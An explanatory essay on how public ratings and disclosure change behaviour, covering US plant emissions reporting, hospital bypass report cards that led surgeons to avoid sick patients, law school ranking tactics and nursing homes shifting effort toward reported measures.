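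### What American plants learned from each other

From 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required thousands of industrial plants to measure and report their greenhouse-gas emissions, which made up about half the country's total. Most plants' figures had not been public before, and they were often broken down by individual boiler or furnace. The EPA published the first batch in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared the plants with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing for years, and found that the US plants' emissions fell by 7.9 per cent relative to those of the Canadian plants after publication.

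The two-year delay makes it possible to test the saying that what gets measured gets managed. In 2010 and 2011 the plants measured their emissions and reported them to the EPA, but the figures were not yet public. Tomar estimated what the plants had emitted before the programme began and found no significant response to private measurement and reporting, but emissions fell after the figures were published.

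Tomar's explanation is that managers benchmarked their plants against competitors' and found out where their own were wasteful. The manager of a cement works knows roughly how much cement a local rival sells. Once the rival's emissions are public, the manager can work out which plant burns more fuel per tonne of cement.

The delay in publishing the data also gives the best available answer to the objection that dirty plants were just drifting back to normal. The first data managers read, in early 2012, covered 2010. The 2011 figures existed but weren't public yet. If plants were just drifting back to normal, the more recent figures should have predicted the 2012 cuts better. Tomar found that a plant's 2010 emissions intensity compared with its peers predicted its cuts, and that its 2011 intensity did not. The gap between high and low emitters in the same industry also narrowed, by 20 to 31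 per cent depending on the measure.

Was the improvement real? The evidence here is more mixed than in the UK:

- Plants certified their own figures, without an outside verifier. The EPA ran electronic checks and could impose fines of up to $37,500 a day, but by the time of the study it had never taken enforcement action. Publication gave plants a new reason to shade their numbers, so the timing of the cuts doesn't exclude misreporting.
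- Moving production abroad seems an unlikely explanation. The cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement and concrete, whose products are too heavy to ship far.
- Plants did not simply produce less, as far as Tomar could tell. Output figures weren't available, so Tomar used other pollutants as a stand-in. A paper mill that turns wood into pulp gives off certain fumes in proportion to the pulp, however efficiently it burns its fuel. Carbon dioxide per unit of output fell by about 7 per cent, though the result was no longer statistically significant with all the control variables included.
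- US companies' capital spending rose relative to that of Canadian ones, by about 2.5 per cent of assets. Separate EPA records also show plants adopting combustion processes more like those of their low-carbon neighbours. Neither would happen if the cuts existed only on paper, although the records on processes had no Canadian comparison.

Tomar found little sign of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. The share prices of high-emitting and low-emitting companies moved similarly around the publication date. Politics seemed to matter more. Plants cut emissions about 5 per cent more in states whose senators voted for climate legislation, presumably because managers there took the prospect of regulation more seriously. When the US securities regulator proposed including emissions in company filings, Tomar (2023) wrote in a blog post that such a rule could instead work through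 investor scrutiny, as other research suggested.

### A number or a grade

Companies have fewer ways to game a published emissions figure than a published grade, because the tonnes of carbon dioxide they emit are close to what disclosure is meant to reduce. A company can't lower the figure by writing a policy document, so the only ways left to game it are to misreport emissions or move them elsewhere. Detailed figures can also help engineers find which boiler is wasting fuel, which they couldn't learn from a "poor" rating.

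But an emissions figure is useful only to readers who can interpret it, and few people could say whether 800,000 tonnes a year is a lot for a steel company. Readers can understand a grade without that knowledge, and a grade is much easier to put in a headline.

Indonesia's environment agency had little power to enforce its water-pollution rules, so in 1995 it began rating factories by colour under a programme called PROPER. Gold and green meant a factory did better than the law required, blue meant it complied, red meant it fell short, and black meant it had made no effort and was causing serious damage. Of the first 187 factories, about two-thirds were rated red or black. The agency at first named only the few green factories and gave the others about six months to improve before it published their colours. Some improved their rating before the deadline, and within about a year and a half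 roughly half of the factories complied.

Better colour ratings don't prove that factories pollute less, so Jorge García, Thomas Sterner and Shakeb Afsah examined discharges in a 2007 study. They estimated that the programme cut two standard measures of organic water pollution by about a third, with the strongest response from factories with poor records. This supports Chatterji and Toffel's finding with evidence from a very different country, though with some of the same uncertainty about self-reported data. The rater was also the regulator, so a factory manager who received a red rating might have worried about the neighbours or about what the agency would do next.

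PROPER's colours had a clear meaning because they were based on whether a factory obeyed the law. A KLD rating covered more, including a company's products and environmental communications, and relied partly on analysts' judgement of news reports, company documents and conversations with managers.

### Do the grades track pollution?

In 2009, Chatterji, Toffel and the economist David Levine compared KLD's environmental ratings with what companies did afterwards. Companies with more concerns went on to pollute somewhat more and break more environmental rules, but strengths predicted neither. A possible reason is that most concerns recorded past events, such as large emissions or a penalty, and past pollution is a good guide to future pollution. Several strengths, by contrast, rewarded programmes and communications, which a company can have without polluting less.

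Sharkey and Bromley, like Chatterji and Toffel before them, counted a company as poorly rated only if it had at least one concern and no strengths. When Sharkey and Bromley counted concerns and strengths separately, the number of concerns was related to later cuts in emissions, but the number of strengths generally wasn't. Companies therefore seemed to pollute less in response to the concerns, which were the part of the rating that measured pollution.

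KLD was one of several rating agencies, which often disagree. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters in a 2022 paper. The correlation between two raters' scores for the same companies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies agree almost completely.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon traced 56 per cent of the disagreement to measurement, with raters using different indicators for the same thing. Another 38 per cent came from scope, because some raters covered topics that others left out, and only 6 per cent came from the weights. In the paint factory example, two conservation groups would disagree mostly because one judged discharge by the factory's reports and the other by river samples. Very little of their disagreement would come from one giving discharge 50 points and the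 other 40. Part of the measurement gap looked like a halo effect, in which a rater who thought well of a company overall also gave it higher marks on particular topics.

A company that one rater calls a leader and another calls a laggard has little idea what to fix. It can also put the first rating in its annual report and leave out the second.

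## How hospital report cards changed which patients were treated

A factory's emissions depend mostly on the factory, but a hospital can lower its death rate either by giving better care or by treating healthier patients. Researchers have studied this closely in heart-bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked artery. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards listing death rates for the operation in the early 1990s.

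### What the states published

The US government had already begun publishing hospital death rates in 1986. Normand and Shahian (2007), in *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling*, recount that critics said the figures took too little account of how ill patients were. One of the institutions with a high death rate was a hospice. The government suspended publication in 1994.

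New York's health department collected better data. From 1989 it kept a record of every bypass patient, covering about 40 conditions such as diabetes, kidney failure and earlier heart attacks. In December 1990 it published each hospital's death rate, raw and adjusted for how sick the patients were. It later published figures for individual surgeons. The newspaper *Newsday* had sued the state to obtain death rates by provider, as *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume* describes. Pennsylvania published adjusted figures for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

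Risk adjustment means correcting an outcome score for how difficult the cases were. New York's statisticians used the records of all bypass patients in the state to estimate how much each condition raises the chance of death. This gives every patient a predicted risk. Adding up the risks of one hospital's patients gives the number of deaths to expect if the hospital is average, and then

adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

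Normand and Shahian's figures for Massachusetts in 2002 show why the adjustment matters. Two hospitals each had 15 deaths, one among 381 patients (3.9 per cent) and the other among 419 (3.6 per cent), so the first looked slightly worse. But its patients were sicker, with an expected death rate of 2.9 per cent, against 1.9 per cent at the second. With a statewide rate of 2.2 per cent, the formula gives adjusted rates of about 2.9 per cent for the first hospital and 4.1 per cent for the second.

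### How a surgeon gains by declining patients

The formula can adjust only for what is on the form. Suppose 1,000 people need a bypass from one surgeon over several years. The form lists no condition for 800 of them, and the formula correctly gives each a 2 per cent risk of dying. The other 200 have diabetes, and the formula gives each a 5 per cent risk. That is right on average, but the form doesn't record how advanced the diabetes is. Half of these patients have mild diabetes and a true risk of 2 per cent, and half have advanced diabetes and a true risk of 8 per cent.

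If the surgeon operates on everyone, the formula gives 16 + 10 = 26 expected deaths, and 16 + 2 + 8 = 26 patients die. The surgeon's adjusted rate therefore equals the statewide rate of 3 per cent.

If the surgeon declines the 100 patients with advanced diabetes, the formula predicts 16 + 5 = 21 deaths among the remaining 900, but only 16 + 2 = 18 die. The adjusted rate falls to 18/21 × 3, or about 2.6 per cent, though the surgeon operates no better than before. Declining all 200 people with diabetes would not lower the rate, because predicted and actual deaths would both fall to 16. This kind of selection lowers the adjusted rate only when the surgeon knows something about a patient that the formula omits.

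*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) argues that surgeons usually know more about their patients' risk than the formula captures. It also gives two reasons surgeons might avoid sick patients even when the formula is accurate. First, the gap between good and bad surgeons is probably widest on difficult cases, so a weak surgeon who sticks to easy ones is harder to identify. Second, chance strongly affects death rates when the numbers are small. A surgeon who does 100 of these operations a year can expect 2.6 deaths, so one extra death raises the adjusted rate by more than a percentage point. Surgeons who fear a ruined reputation more than they value a good year may therefore avoid sick patients.

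### New York's falling death rate

Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, studied all 57,187 patients who had a bypass and no other heart surgery in the state between 1989 and 1992. The actual death rate fell from 3.52 to 2.78 per cent, and the risk-adjusted rate fell by 41 per cent, from 4.17 to 2.45 per cent. Hannan and colleagues believed that the state's reporting programme had played a significant role in the decline.

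The adjusted rate fell so much further because patients were recorded as being sicker. Judging by the figures, expected deaths per patient rose by about a third in three years, which accounts for slightly more than half of the fall in the adjusted rate. Surgeons may have been taking on harder cases. But hospitals filled in the forms themselves, and in 1995 Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld raised the possibility that hospitals had changed how they recorded risk factors.

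In the example above, suppose the surgeon operates on all 1,000 patients but records diabetes for 100 of the 800 who had no recorded condition. Expected deaths rise from 26 to 29 and the adjusted rate falls from 3 to 2.7 per cent, even though the patients, the surgery and the number of deaths are unchanged. This is misreporting if those 100 people don't have diabetes, but if they do and nobody had recorded it before, the new rate is more accurate. Similarly, a factory can deserve the points it gets for documenting an old practice.

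Normand and Shahian describe other tricks. A surgeon who expects a bad outcome can add a trivial second procedure, such as closing a small hole in the heart, so that the operation no longer counts as a plain bypass and is left out of the report. A hospital can also transfer a dying patient so that the death happens elsewhere. Florence Nightingale noticed some hospitals doing this in the nineteenth century. Before Massachusetts published its first report card, three senior surgeons checked 724 patients' charts and made 835 changes to the data.

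Coding can't explain all of New York's progress, since the actual death rate fell too. But death rates after bypass surgery were falling across the country. *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) compared New York with Massachusetts, which then had no report card, and with northern New England, where hospitals shared their results confidentially. The declines were of similar size. A 1998 study by Eric Peterson and colleagues, using national records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, found a larger decline in New York than nationwide. According to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33 per cent among New York's Medicare patients and by 19 per cent nationwide. Neither study could show whether New York's surgeons were turning people away, because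 both counted deaths only among patients who had the operation.

### What doctors said about turning patients away

Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed Pennsylvania's heart doctors for a study published in 1996. Sixty-three per cent of the surgeons said the report cards had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 per cent of the cardiologists, who refer patients for surgery, said they had more trouble finding a surgeon for such patients. Surgeons who resented being rated had a reason to exaggerate the harm, but the cardiologists, whom the report cards didn't rate, described much the same thing.

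In a 1999 New York study, surgeons were more likely to refuse high-risk bypass patients than similarly high-risk patients with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. The state published results for bypasses but not for aortic repairs, so a general dislike of risky operations doesn't explain the difference. Sixty-two per cent of the surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk patient in the previous year because of public reporting.

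None of this shows what happened to any patients whom surgeons refused. They may have found another surgeon, possibly a better one, or left the state. One study found that the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio received more high-risk patients from New York after the report cards began, but Peterson and colleagues found that the share of New York bypass patients who had the operation out of state fell from 12.5 to 11.3 per cent.

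### Following patients who might have needed surgery

Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to study nearly a million older Americans who had a bypass and about 1.8 million who were admitted to hospital with a new heart attack, many of whom might benefit from a bypass. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but almost everyone who survives a heart attack goes to hospital, so a report card can't easily change who is in the heart attack group.

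The study measured how sick patients were by how much hospitals had spent on them in the year before admission and how many days they had been in hospital. This measure is crude because it reflects general health more than the state of the heart, but a surgeon can't change it by ticking a box. The table shows how average spending in the year before admission changed between 1990 and 1994, adjusted for inflation.

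| | Bypass patients | Heart-attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | −7.0% | +8.5% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | −1.6% | +8.6% |
| All states without these report cards | +0.1% | +9.4% |

Heart-attack patients' health changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass patients became healthier in the two states with report cards. In a fuller analysis, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the severity of bypass patients' illness fell by 3.7 to 5.3 per cent relative to other states. On New York's own forms, bypass patients had appeared to get much sicker over some of the same years. Both could be right if patients had worse hearts but better general health. Still, the contrast adds to the suspicion about coding.

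The report cards also improved the matching of patients to hospitals. Sicker patients probably gain the most from a good hospital. In New York and Pennsylvania, the heart-attack patients within each hospital became more alike in severity, as would happen if sicker and healthier patients were sorting themselves into different hospitals. The sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a stand-in for high-quality hospitals.

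To find out whether patients ended up better off, the researchers followed the heart-attack patients for a year. Patients counted as sicker if they had been in hospital during the year before the attack, as about 29 per cent had. Angioplasty is an alternative to a bypass in which a doctor opens the artery from the inside, usually with a small balloon. Changes in the table below are in percentage points, except for spending. The ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's report cards began to have an effect, 1991 or 1993.

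| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bypass | Up 0.8 to 1.4 | Almost no change |
| Had angioplasty | No clear change | Down 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | Down 0.2 | Up a little over 2 |
| Returned with another heart attack | Little change | Up 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Died | No clear change | Up 0.8 or no clear change |
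| Hospital spending | Up about 3% | Up 5 to 6% |

Healthier patients had more operations and gained very little from them. Sicker patients had fewer procedures and did worse, and their care still cost more, partly because more of them were readmitted. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run. When they compared New York and Pennsylvania only with the three neighbouring states, the increase in heart failure among sicker patients was statistically significant, but the rise in spending no longer was.

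### Why deaths can fall among treated patients and rise overall

When Dranove and colleagues ran the same analysis on bypass patients alone, the one-year death rate did fall, by about one percentage point, close to what Peterson and colleagues had found.

The example of the surgeon shows how both results can be true. The 100 people with advanced diabetes still have heart disease after the surgeon declines them. Suppose 15 of them die on drugs alone, when 8 would have died with surgery. Deaths among the surgeon's patients fall from 26 in 1,000 (2.6 per cent) to 18 in 900 (2 per cent), but deaths among all 1,000 people who needed help rise from 26 to 33. A study that includes only people who had the operation will find the fall in deaths among the surgeon's patients and miss the overall rise.

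The harm depends on what happens to the patients surgeons turn away. If only 5 of the 100 would have died on drugs alone, turning them away would have saved three lives. Some doctors may well have been operating on people too frail to benefit, but the outcomes for sicker heart-attack patients suggest this was not usually the case.

California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness rather than by operation, so heart-attack patients counted whether or not they had surgery. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that surgery had shifted toward healthier patients in these states. However, California's reports had only just begun when the study's data ended, and both states used less detailed medical information.

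### How well the finding holds up

Bypass patients can become healthier on average because surgeons refuse sick people or because they operate on more healthy people. The second explained most of the change in the main estimates for heart-attack patients. Sicker patients clearly received fewer bypasses only in the comparison with neighbouring states, by about 10 for every 1,000 patients.

The harm also looks large relative to the change in treatment. For every 1,000 sicker patients, the main estimates imply about 16 fewer angioplasties, almost no change in bypasses, and more than 20 extra returns to hospital with heart failure. The drop in angioplasties can hardly explain all of those extra returns. Dranove and colleagues pointed to delays, since fewer patients had a procedure within a day of arriving, and to changes in care that their data didn't capture. Some other change in New York and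 Pennsylvania at the same time could also explain the harm. The researchers checked whether the two states were already following different trends before the report cards, and the main effects on surgery and heart failure remained.

The economists Chen and Meinecke pointed out that Dranove and colleagues couldn't fully separate surgeons choosing patients from patients choosing surgeons. They therefore studied a period when Pennsylvania's hospitals and surgeons received the report cards but the public did not. They found no selection, and deaths fell by only 0.05 percentage points, according to a summary of their paper on the blog Healthcare Economist, *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012). The report cards seem to have caused little gaming but also little improvement when the public couldn't see them. This fits a Wisconsin experiment in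 which hospitals did more to improve when their results were public.

Dranove and colleagues were careful to call their result short-run. Their data covered at most the first four years of each programme, too little time for bad surgeons to leave or for hospitals to invest heavily in better care. Later studies found some evidence of both kinds of change:

- Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, followed New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999. After the state first named a hospital as having high mortality, its adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8 per cent, and stayed lower for about three years. These hospitals lost about a tenth of their bypass patients in the first year, but the ones they lost were mostly healthier patients, so they had not improved their figures by shedding difficult cases.
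- Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The Predictive Accuracy of the New York State … Report-Card System*, found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Patients who picked a top performer from the latest report had about half the chance of dying of those who picked from the bottom quarter.
- Hannan and colleagues (2003), in *Provider Profiling and Quality Improvement Efforts in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery*, compared regions between 1994 and 1999. New Jersey, the only one to start its programme in those years, was also the only one where adjusted deaths among Medicare patients fell significantly.

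Some of the gains at named hospitals probably came from luck evening out, as with poorly rated polluters. Cutler and colleagues also compared New York hospitals with one another, which would not have shown whether surgeons across the state had all become more cautious at once. Their study is good evidence that bad hospitals improved, but weak evidence that sick patients could still get surgery.

### Angioplasty

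Several states later published death rates for angioplasty, where doctors may be more tempted to avoid sick patients. Many heart-attack patients who arrive in cardiogenic shock, when the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood, die even with the best treatment. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (2019) cites studies which found that these patients are less likely to get angioplasty in states that publish results. In a survey of New York's angioplasty doctors, 83 per cent of the 120 who replied agreed that publishing individual doctors' death rates might keep the procedure from high-risk patients who could benefit.

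Deaths after angioplasty (PCI) are also a poorer guide to a doctor's skill. In the 1990s, most patients who died after the procedure seemed to have suffered a complication of it. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* (2024) explains that more recent reviews of individual deaths have traced most of them to how ill the patient already was. When a doctor's death rate depends mostly on how ill the patients are, the doctor can lower it much more by declining the sickest patients than by working more carefully.

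Reviews of the wider evidence still lean towards a benefit. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, noted that pooled studies, mostly of North American heart patients, suggest that public reporting may reduce deaths, but that results vary too much between studies for much confidence. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, found modest improvements in some outcomes, but also signs that surgeons avoid high-risk cases. Neither review establishes how many of the studies behind those improvements counted untreated patients.

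## How universities and nursing homes shifted effort toward what is counted

Universities and nursing homes have often responded to ratings by diverting effort from what isn't counted to what is. This differs from changing who enters the figures, as a surgeon does by turning away a sick patient. Effort diversion is hard to classify as improvement or gaming because the work is real and part of the service gets better, but there is rarely a good figure for what the neglected part was worth. Raters would probably have used such a figure if it existed.

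### One formula for every law school

The best-studied case is the ranking of American law schools by U.S. News & World Report. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007) draws on 140 interviews with law school administrators, faculty and staff, and 30 with business school administrators for comparison.

U.S. News first ranked law schools in 1987 by polling 183 deans, of whom 96 replied, and counting how often each school appeared in their top tens. In 1990 it switched to an annual ranking based on a formula. The law school ranking soon covered every accredited school, while those for other professions listed only the top 25 or 50. By the mid-2000s, two opinion surveys, one of academics and one of lawyers and judges, made up 40 per cent of a school's score. The rest came from new students' test scores and grades, graduates' jobs and bar exam results, spending per student, and smaller items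 such as the number of books in the library.

Sociologists call it reactivity when people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. In a companion paper, also from 2007, Espeland and Sauder traced law schools' reactivity to two mechanisms.

Rankings can become self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose two law schools are equally good, but chance puts one 48th and the other 53rd, just outside the top tier of 50. Applicants with high test scores prefer the first school, so its figures improve the next year. The academics who answer the ranking's survey know little about most of the schools on their list, and some will rely on the previous ranking. The university may also give more money to a law school that is rising. After a few years the first school has stronger students, so the ranking looks accurate even though it helped create the difference.

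The other mechanism was commensuration, which means turning unlike qualities into one number. In a single ranking, a school that trains local prosecutors in evening classes appears as a worse version of one that trains law professors, perhaps 90 places lower, even though they are different kinds of school. The ranking hides anything the formula leaves out and turns tiny differences in score into exact differences in rank that applicants and trustees can read at a glance.

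### What the schools changed

Almost every law school analyzed the ranking formula to find the items it could change. In admissions, these were the median test score and the median undergraduate grade. The median is the middle value, so a school with 99 new students that wants a median test score of 165 needs 50 of them to score 165 or more. The other 49 can score far lower without affecting the median. The school can fill those places with people who have excellent grades, which raises the median grade. If 50 students meet the test target and 50 meet the grade target, only one of the 99 has to meet both. An applicant who falls just short of both targets helps the school reach neither, and may lose a place to someone who meets one but falls far short of the other.

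Test scores predict law school grades to some extent, so selecting on them makes some sense. But the practice left admissions staff less able to consider anything else about an applicant. In later work, administrators told Espeland and Sauder that the ranking made it harder to admit students from minority groups with lower average scores.

Administrators consistently told Sauder and Espeland that law schools were spending more on merit scholarships to improve the statistics of the incoming class. This benefited applicants with high scores, who could use one school's offer to negotiate a better one from another. Applicants who needed help with the fees but wouldn't raise a school's median had less chance of getting it. Because the schools were competing for the same applicants, the money couldn't raise the standard of law students in general and mostly moved strong applicants from one school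 to another.

Schools also spent more on marketing to raise their reputation scores, including on glossy brochures for survey respondents that had no clear benefit for students.

Other changes were closer to bookkeeping. U.S. News counted spending per student in its rankings, and the New York Times reported in 2005 that the University of Illinois law school had listed $8.78 million in spending on online legal research services. That was roughly the services' market price and about 80 times what the school paid, but reporting the higher figure gave students no additional services.

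For years the formula counted only the scores of full-time entrants, so some schools moved applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes. Some of those applicants may have been glad of a place they would not otherwise have had. In 2009 U.S. News began counting part-time students too, and George Washington University, which had a large part-time programme, fell from 20th to 28th. The change also gave schools a reason to shrink evening programmes that served people with jobs. Transfer students were still not counted, so a school could admit a smaller first-year class with higher scores and fill the empty seats with transfers a year later.

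The ranking also counted the share of graduates in work, with mixed effects on students. Careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to ask whether they had jobs, which left less time to help anyone find one. Some schools gave unemployed graduates short-term jobs that covered the date of the count. But schools that hired more careers advisers or helped weak students prepare for the bar exam gave students help they badly needed. Most of the administrators in *Fear of Falling* thought the ranking did more harm than good, though a minority thought it had made law schools perform better and had given applicants useful information.

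### Why schools complied with a ranking they resented

One dean told Sauder and Espeland that the rankings were "a fact of life". Even deans who thought the formula foolish expected applicants to act on it. When the two sociologists analysed admissions figures, they found that a school's rank did significantly affect how many people applied, how many of those were elite students, and how many accepted an offer. Employers, alumni and university presidents also watched the rankings. A dean who ignored them would therefore lose good applicants to one who didn't, and the school would then fall further in the rankings. *Rating the rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes reactions within schools that ranged from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fears of dismissal.

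Business schools had more room to dispute their rankings. When Business Week magazine published its 1992 ranking, Kimberly Elsbach and Roderick Kramer interviewed 43 people at eight schools in the top 20. Earlier rankings had mostly relied on reputation among deans, which favoured research. Business Week instead surveyed recent graduates and corporate recruiters, and schools with famous researchers found that research hardly counted. Emory University's *Finding the right pond; key to surviving identity threats* quotes a Berkeley administrator complaining that "they just didn't look at the right measures". Someone at Carnegie Mellon said the ranking had overlooked how innovative the school's programme was.

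Elsbach and Kramer found that people who identified strongly with a school defended it by stressing categories in which it would have ranked highly. In Elsbach's words, "anyone can be number one if you come up with the right niche". This disputed the rating without changing the score, and people did it largely so they could keep thinking well of the place where they worked. The ranking still mattered to the schools, and Elsbach called Business Week's "the list to be on" for recruiting students. Corley and Gioia interviewed senior managers at the top 50 American business schools for *The Rankings Game*, and most described the whole process as a game.

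The business school administrators in *Fear of Falling* also reported moving money around and gaming the criteria. But several publications ranked business schools, with differing results, whereas law schools had one dominant ranking. A business school dean could therefore point to the most favourable list, a small drop on any one list mattered less, and outsiders were more sceptical of them all.

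### The withdrawals of 2022 and 2023

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which U.S. News had placed first every year since 1990, announced that it would stop supplying data for the ranking. Harvard Law School followed the same day, and more than 40 law schools eventually joined them. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the ranking counted against schools that funded public-interest jobs for their graduates, and that it pushed schools to award scholarships for test scores rather than need. Harvard Medical School withdrew in January 2023, and more than a dozen medical schools followed.

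The law schools couldn't leave the rankings because their accreditor, the American Bar Association, requires them to publish their students' test scores, bar exam results and employment data. U.S. News ranked them from these public records, using a rewritten formula.

| Share of a law school's score | Mid-2000s | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions of academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% |
| New students' test scores and grades, and the acceptance rate | 25% | 10% |
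| Graduates' jobs and bar exam results | 20% | 58% |
| Spending, staffing and library | 15% | 7% |

U.S. News dropped spending per student, the item behind the Illinois episode, because it wasn't in the public records. It also began giving full credit for long-term public-interest jobs that a school funds, as Yale had wanted. Yale tied with Stanford for first that year, so leaving had hurt it very little.

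Schools still shift effort toward what is counted, but the new weights direct that effort somewhere more useful. A school that moves money from brochures to bar exam preparation will gain points, and most students would approve. It could also gain points by rejecting applicants who seem likely to fail the exam, or by dismissing such students before they take it.

Medical schools had more leverage because U.S. News relied more on data they supplied themselves. In 2024 it replaced the numbered medical ranking with four broad tiers and left schools that had sent no data unranked. The effect of withholding data depends largely on whether the rater has another source. In September 2026, several leading high schools in western New York fell thousands of places in the U.S. News high school ranking, though nothing suggests that their teaching had got worse. *Many Western New York high schools plunge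 in U.S. News rankings* (Wooten, 2026) reported that the state had not allowed the release of results from Advanced Placement (college-level) courses.

U.S. News also continues to change how it ranks whole universities. *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking after 15 years* (The Daily Princetonian, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took first place after U.S. News added a factor for graduates' earnings by major. Such a change can make two universities swap places even if neither has done anything differently. Colleges still care about the rankings. In *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes*, Moody (2026) described many press releases celebrating the latest results, including some from colleges that had fallen in the rankings.

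### A cleaner test in nursing homes

The law school research shows in detail how people respond to a ranking, but it can't show whether legal education got better or worse. U.S. News ranked every accredited school, which left no unranked group for comparison, and nobody had an independent measure of teaching. Administrators who disliked the ranking may also have blamed it for changes that would have happened anyway.

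American nursing homes offer a better test because government inspectors check them on about 190 points, whether or not a rating covers those points. In 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare began the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, which published a few measures of residents' health for each home so that families could compare homes. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu 2012) found that scores improved on the reported measures and deteriorated on the unreported ones. It found no evidence that homes had cut staff or other inputs. They seem to have shifted effort from unreported to reported measures, as the two-task model predicts. Families also began to respond to the published scores when choosing a home, which gave homes an incentive to raise them.

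Lu's companion paper on the same policy, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, compares homes in states that adopted the policy at different times. The agency started with six pilot states in April 2002 and went nationwide in November. The sample was 5,434 homes inspected between January and September of that year. Some homes in the pilot states were inspected before April and some after, so Lu could make a difference-in-differences comparison with states that did not yet have the policy. Before April, violations per inspection had followed parallel trends in both sets of states.

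| | Change in the pilot states |
|---|---|
| *Reported measures* | |
| Residents confined to bed | Improved |
| Residents with bladder or bowel problems | Improved by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.6% |
| Help with daily activities, moving about, depression | No significant change |
| *Inspectors' findings* | |
| Violations of all kinds | Up by 1.2 per inspection |
| Unreported aspects of medical and nursing care | Almost no change |
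| Quality of life and administration | Significantly more violations |

Nursing homes didn't improve on every measure the agency published. Lu suggested that some measures were too expensive to improve, since even excellent nursing can't get a resident who has lost the ability to walk to dress and bathe alone. Not all unreported work suffered, because some of it resembles the reported work. A nurse who gets residents out of bed more often, for example, may also notice a sore or a missed drug. Lu thought these gains roughly offset the losses in unreported care. Quality of life, which in the federal rules includes dignity and social activities, overlapped less with the reported work and seems to have suffered from the competition for nurses' time.

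Nonprofit homes had fewer violations overall than commercial ones, but the policy shifted their effort toward what was reported just as much. Nonprofits that got a larger share of their income from donations tended to do worse on the unreported points, perhaps because donors also look at what is published.

Nursing homes could have favored healthier residents, as some surgeons favored healthier patients, but Lu found no significant change in how healthy residents were. The published measures also included risk adjustment.

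### How far to trust the result

With only six pilot states, anything else that happened in them in the spring of 2002 could look like an effect of the policy. Lu found no sign that they differed from the other states beforehand, but a test on so few states would miss all but large differences. The data also end within six months of the policy's start, when homes may have rushed to improve the published figures but not yet hired anyone. Homes report residents' conditions themselves, so part of the improvement could come from changes in reporting rather than care. Inspectors recorded the violations, so self-reporting can't explain their rise.

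The government already published the "unreported" violations, but in long lists that few families could use. Lu therefore found that homes neglected what was hard to look up, which is probably the more common situation for a rated organisation.

A 2009 study of the same policy by Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Gregory Kruse had more hopeful results. It looked at patients who were in nursing homes for a short stay after hospital, and found that both reported and unreported care improved on average after publication began. The gains in unreported care were largest at homes that scored well or were improving on the reported measures, while at low-scoring homes unreported care stayed the same or got worse. Well-run homes may be able to raise their published scores by managing everything better, while struggling homes have to take nurses away from unreported care. If so, effort diversion is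 worst in the homes where care is already poor.

Nursing homes can also shift effort toward the time of an inspection. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper on nursing home inspections, reports that homes respond strongly to an inspection in several core areas of care, and that nearly all of the response disappears as soon as the inspection ends. The resulting ratings are a poor guide to a home's quality on an ordinary day. They still predict which homes are better than others, as one would expect if most homes improve by similar amounts for inspections. The violations in Lu's results were therefore recorded when homes were performing unusually well, and conditions at other times may have been worse.

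### The case for diversion

Lu declined to condemn the homes. The paper on nonprofits uses the phrase "teaching to the test" neutrally, according to a footnote. Nobody knows how much residents benefit from an extra hour of work on each aspect of care. If the published measures are the ones that matter most to old people's health, moving effort toward them is a good use of limited staff, even though other care declines. The same was true of the paint factory when it had been spending too little time on solvent discharge before anyone rated it.

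The argument is fairly strong for a resident whom staff used to leave in bed all day, since people who stay in bed lose strength quickly and may not get it back. It is weaker if staff took the time from conversation and activities that made the day bearable, and a count of violations doesn't show which use of the time a resident would prefer. As with the factory's engineers, the argument justifies diverting effort only up to a point.

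The defence holds for law schools' bar exam preparation and careers advice, which some schools had probably neglected. It fails for merit scholarships and brochures, because schools used these mainly to compete for a fixed number of high places in the rankings. Students without high scores helped to pay for that competition.

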